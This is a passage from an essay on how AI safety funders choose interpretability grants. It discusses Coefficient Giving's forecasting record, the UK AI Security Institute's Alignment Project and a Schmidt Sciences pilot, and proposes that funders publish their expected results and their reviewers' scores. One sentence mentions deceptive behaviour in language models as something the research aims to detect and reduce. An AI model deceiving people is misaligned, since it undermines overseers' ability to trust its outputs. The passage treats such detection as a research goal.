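Coefficient Giving has long described its approach as "hits-based", meaning that it accepts many failures in return for a few large successes. The case for curiosity rests on similar reasoning. Its staff also forecast the results of their grants. In 2022 the organisation reported a Brier score of about 0.22 for more than 700 forecasts that had come due, slightly better than always answering 50%. Those forecasts covered all its causes, so they are weak evidence of how well its staff can judge interpretability.

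The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The project, which prominent researchers advise, offered grants of up to £1 million for research in several subjects, including interpretability. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has asked for interpretability methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. It called this a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment if the work showed signs of meaningful progress.

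Applicants can learn from these announcements what the funders want, but outsiders can't use them to check how well the funders choose. The three organisations do not routinely publish reviewers' scores, the proposals they rejected, or what they expected each interpretability grant to achieve. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a rejected applicant may not want the rejection made public and reviewers may be less frank if others will read their comments. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing the funded projects with those that were narrowly rejected, which would be one of the better ways to find out whether the reviewers' judgement added anything.

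A funder could publish some of this information without embarrassing anyone. Before a pilot starts, it could state which results would count as meaningful progress and how likely it thinks they are. For exploratory grants, it could say who will review the work and when, without naming a target. Several years later, it could also release the average scores of funded and rejected proposals and report what became of both groups.
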